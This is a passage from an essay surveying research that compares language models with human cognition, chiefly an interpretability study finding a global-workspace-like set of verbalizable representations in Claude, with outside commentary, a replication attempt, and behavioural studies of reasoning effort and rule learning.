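The strongest evidence of similarity comes from a study of Claude that borrows global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it. People can describe, control and reason with this information, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains.

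Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. They started from the fact that people can usually put the workspace's contents into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how much a small change in a layer's activations would raise that word's score, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. For example, if raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one text and 0.1 in another, the average effect is 0.2. The activations that most raise a word's score form a direction, which the researchers treat as the model's representation of something it could say. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

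They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, a random swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

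These directions account for only about 10 to 15% of the variation in the model's representation of an unspoken step such as "China". But swapping only that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% when the researchers swapped all the rest. When they also prevented the rest from affecting the word directions, the 28% fell to 6%.

Some tasks don't depend on the word directions. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another test, they removed the ten most active word directions across many layers. The model then failed nearly every question that needed an unspoken intermediate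 step, but could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its reasoning.

This is evidence about the algorithm, because when the researchers changed the representations, the answers changed as expected. The division also resembles one in people, who can speak their own language without thinking about which language it is, but have to bring that fact to mind to answer a question about it. In Opus 4.5, the steps of a longer calculation also appeared in the order a person would follow. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens picked up 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. A model can therefore follow the same order of steps as a person while doing each addition differently.

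The model also resembles people in how it settles on an interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the inputs for two countries. The early layers represented the two countries roughly in proportion to the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the representation was usually close to one country or the other. Human perception has a similar threshold. When researchers repeatedly show people the same very faint image, brain activity tends to spread widely on some trials and die away on others.

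### How far does the parallel go?

Anthropic published three responses by outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible reasoning, which brains and networks both arrive at. Such convergence would support Cannell's argument that there are few efficient designs for a mind.

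They also list differences between the model and the human brain. Loops between brain regions keep information active in the brain's workspace. A transformer passes each token through its layers only once, though it can read its own earlier output. Around 25 word directions are typically active at once in Claude, perhaps representing about six distinct ideas, while people can usually hold three or four items in mind. A model also has all the earlier tokens available at once, so its sense of time is probably very unlike ours.

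Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, offers a simpler reason to expect something like a workspace. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass, a network has to store the 7 somewhere. If many parts of the network produce and use such results, a common format saves each part from learning a separate one for every other part. On this account, Claude has a workspace because it solves problems in several steps, and an alien or a well-designed computer program might have one too. That fits Dehaene and Naccache's idea of a universal solution, but it makes a workspace weaker evidence that a system is specifically human-like.

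Two systems can also have the same kind of workspace and still reason very differently, because the workspace doesn't determine which ideas lead to which others. The plans that worried Bensinger depend on those connections.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, at the research organisation Eleos AI, accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single workspace. They point out that the lens picks out directions with large effects on what the model says later, so one would expect those directions to influence many parts of the network. The lens also finds only concepts that match a single token, so it may miss much of a real workspace and include things that don't belong in it.

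Gurnee and colleagues studied their own company's models, which makes outside checks important. Nanda and two collaborators tried the method on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion weights. They confirmed some of the main findings, including that the lens can reveal unspoken words in multilingual tasks. But the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or perhaps because they made a mistake. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so those results don't clearly show that the model went through the step. Nanda still finds the overall evidence for a shared memory of this kind convincing.

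Pretraining probably creates at least part of the workspace, because the lens also finds meaningful content in a model that has had no post-training. But most of the experiments used the post-trained model, and post-training changes what the workspace contains. In one test, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and then said the pain had gone. While reading this message, the post-trained model had "unsafe" and "dangerous" among its active words, whereas the pretrained model had words such as "pain" and "feels".

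Another difference appeared when the researchers told both models not to think about something while copying a sentence. People find this hard, and in both models the forbidden concept nearly always became active. In the post-trained model, the word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the pretrained one. Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear. The instruction alone might cause it, so the word isn't clear evidence of frustration at having failed. If the model does monitor itself for failure, most of that ability seems to come from post-training, so it isn't good evidence of what next-token prediction produces.

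### Similar effort and similar mistakes

Researchers can also look for shared algorithms by studying behavior, comparing how long people and models take and where they make mistakes. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it can spend longer on a hard problem only by writing more before it answers. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought that the user often doesn't see.

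MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another. Within each type, the problems that took people longest also took the models the most tokens. The differences between types also matched, with arithmetic taking the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles the most. This is a much better match than with human reading times, which larger models tend to fit worse.

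Fedorenko finds the match striking because developers reward these models for correct answers, not for solving problems as people do. But any system that works in steps will spend longer on problems that need more steps. The machine that carries, like almost any calculator that works digit by digit, would take longer to add ten-digit numbers than two-digit ones. The models were also trained on many worked solutions by people, who write more when a problem is harder. A more revealing test would use problems that people find slow for a specifically human reason, such as having to remember an intermediate result, and check whether models also use extra tokens on them.

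The token counts are evidence about behaviour. They may not measure the steps that lead to the answer, since de Varda notes that the models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. These models write at length because of reinforcement learning, so the study provides little evidence about what next-token prediction does by itself.

Researchers at Brown University compared how people and language models learn logical rules. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, people saw shapes of various sizes and colours and had to learn the rule behind a made-up adjective. The rule might be simple, such as "blue", or more complicated, such as "blue or a triangle". People guessed which shapes the adjective described and found out after each guess whether they were right.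 The models did a similar task.

Suppose a learner has seen that a blue circle fits a rule and a red circle doesn't. The rule could still be either "blue" or "blue or a triangle". If it is "blue or a triangle", a learner who prefers simpler rules will first reject a red triangle, then correct itself. The researchers compared how people and models learned, including the mistakes they made along the way, and not just their final answers. Language models matched people better than other computational models did, although they weren't always the most accurate. Roman Feiman, one of the researchers, had believed older arguments that neural networks could never reason logically, but says the results changed his mind.

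The shared mistakes are the more informative part of this result. David Badre, a Brown psychologist who wasn't involved, thinks the results suggest that people and models rely on similar computations. But a learner that tests one rule at a time and one that weighs many rules at once could both reject the red triangle and change their answer after the same correction.

Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher at Brown who wasn't involved either, cautions that it is hard to know whether such a match reflects principles that people and networks share, or just successful imitation. The difference may not matter for Cannell's conclusion, as long as the model imitates people's steps as well as their answers. Researchers could check this with the method used to replace "spider" with "ant". They would look for an active representation of "blue" while the model learns the rule, replace it with "red",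 and see whether the model starts to accept red shapes.
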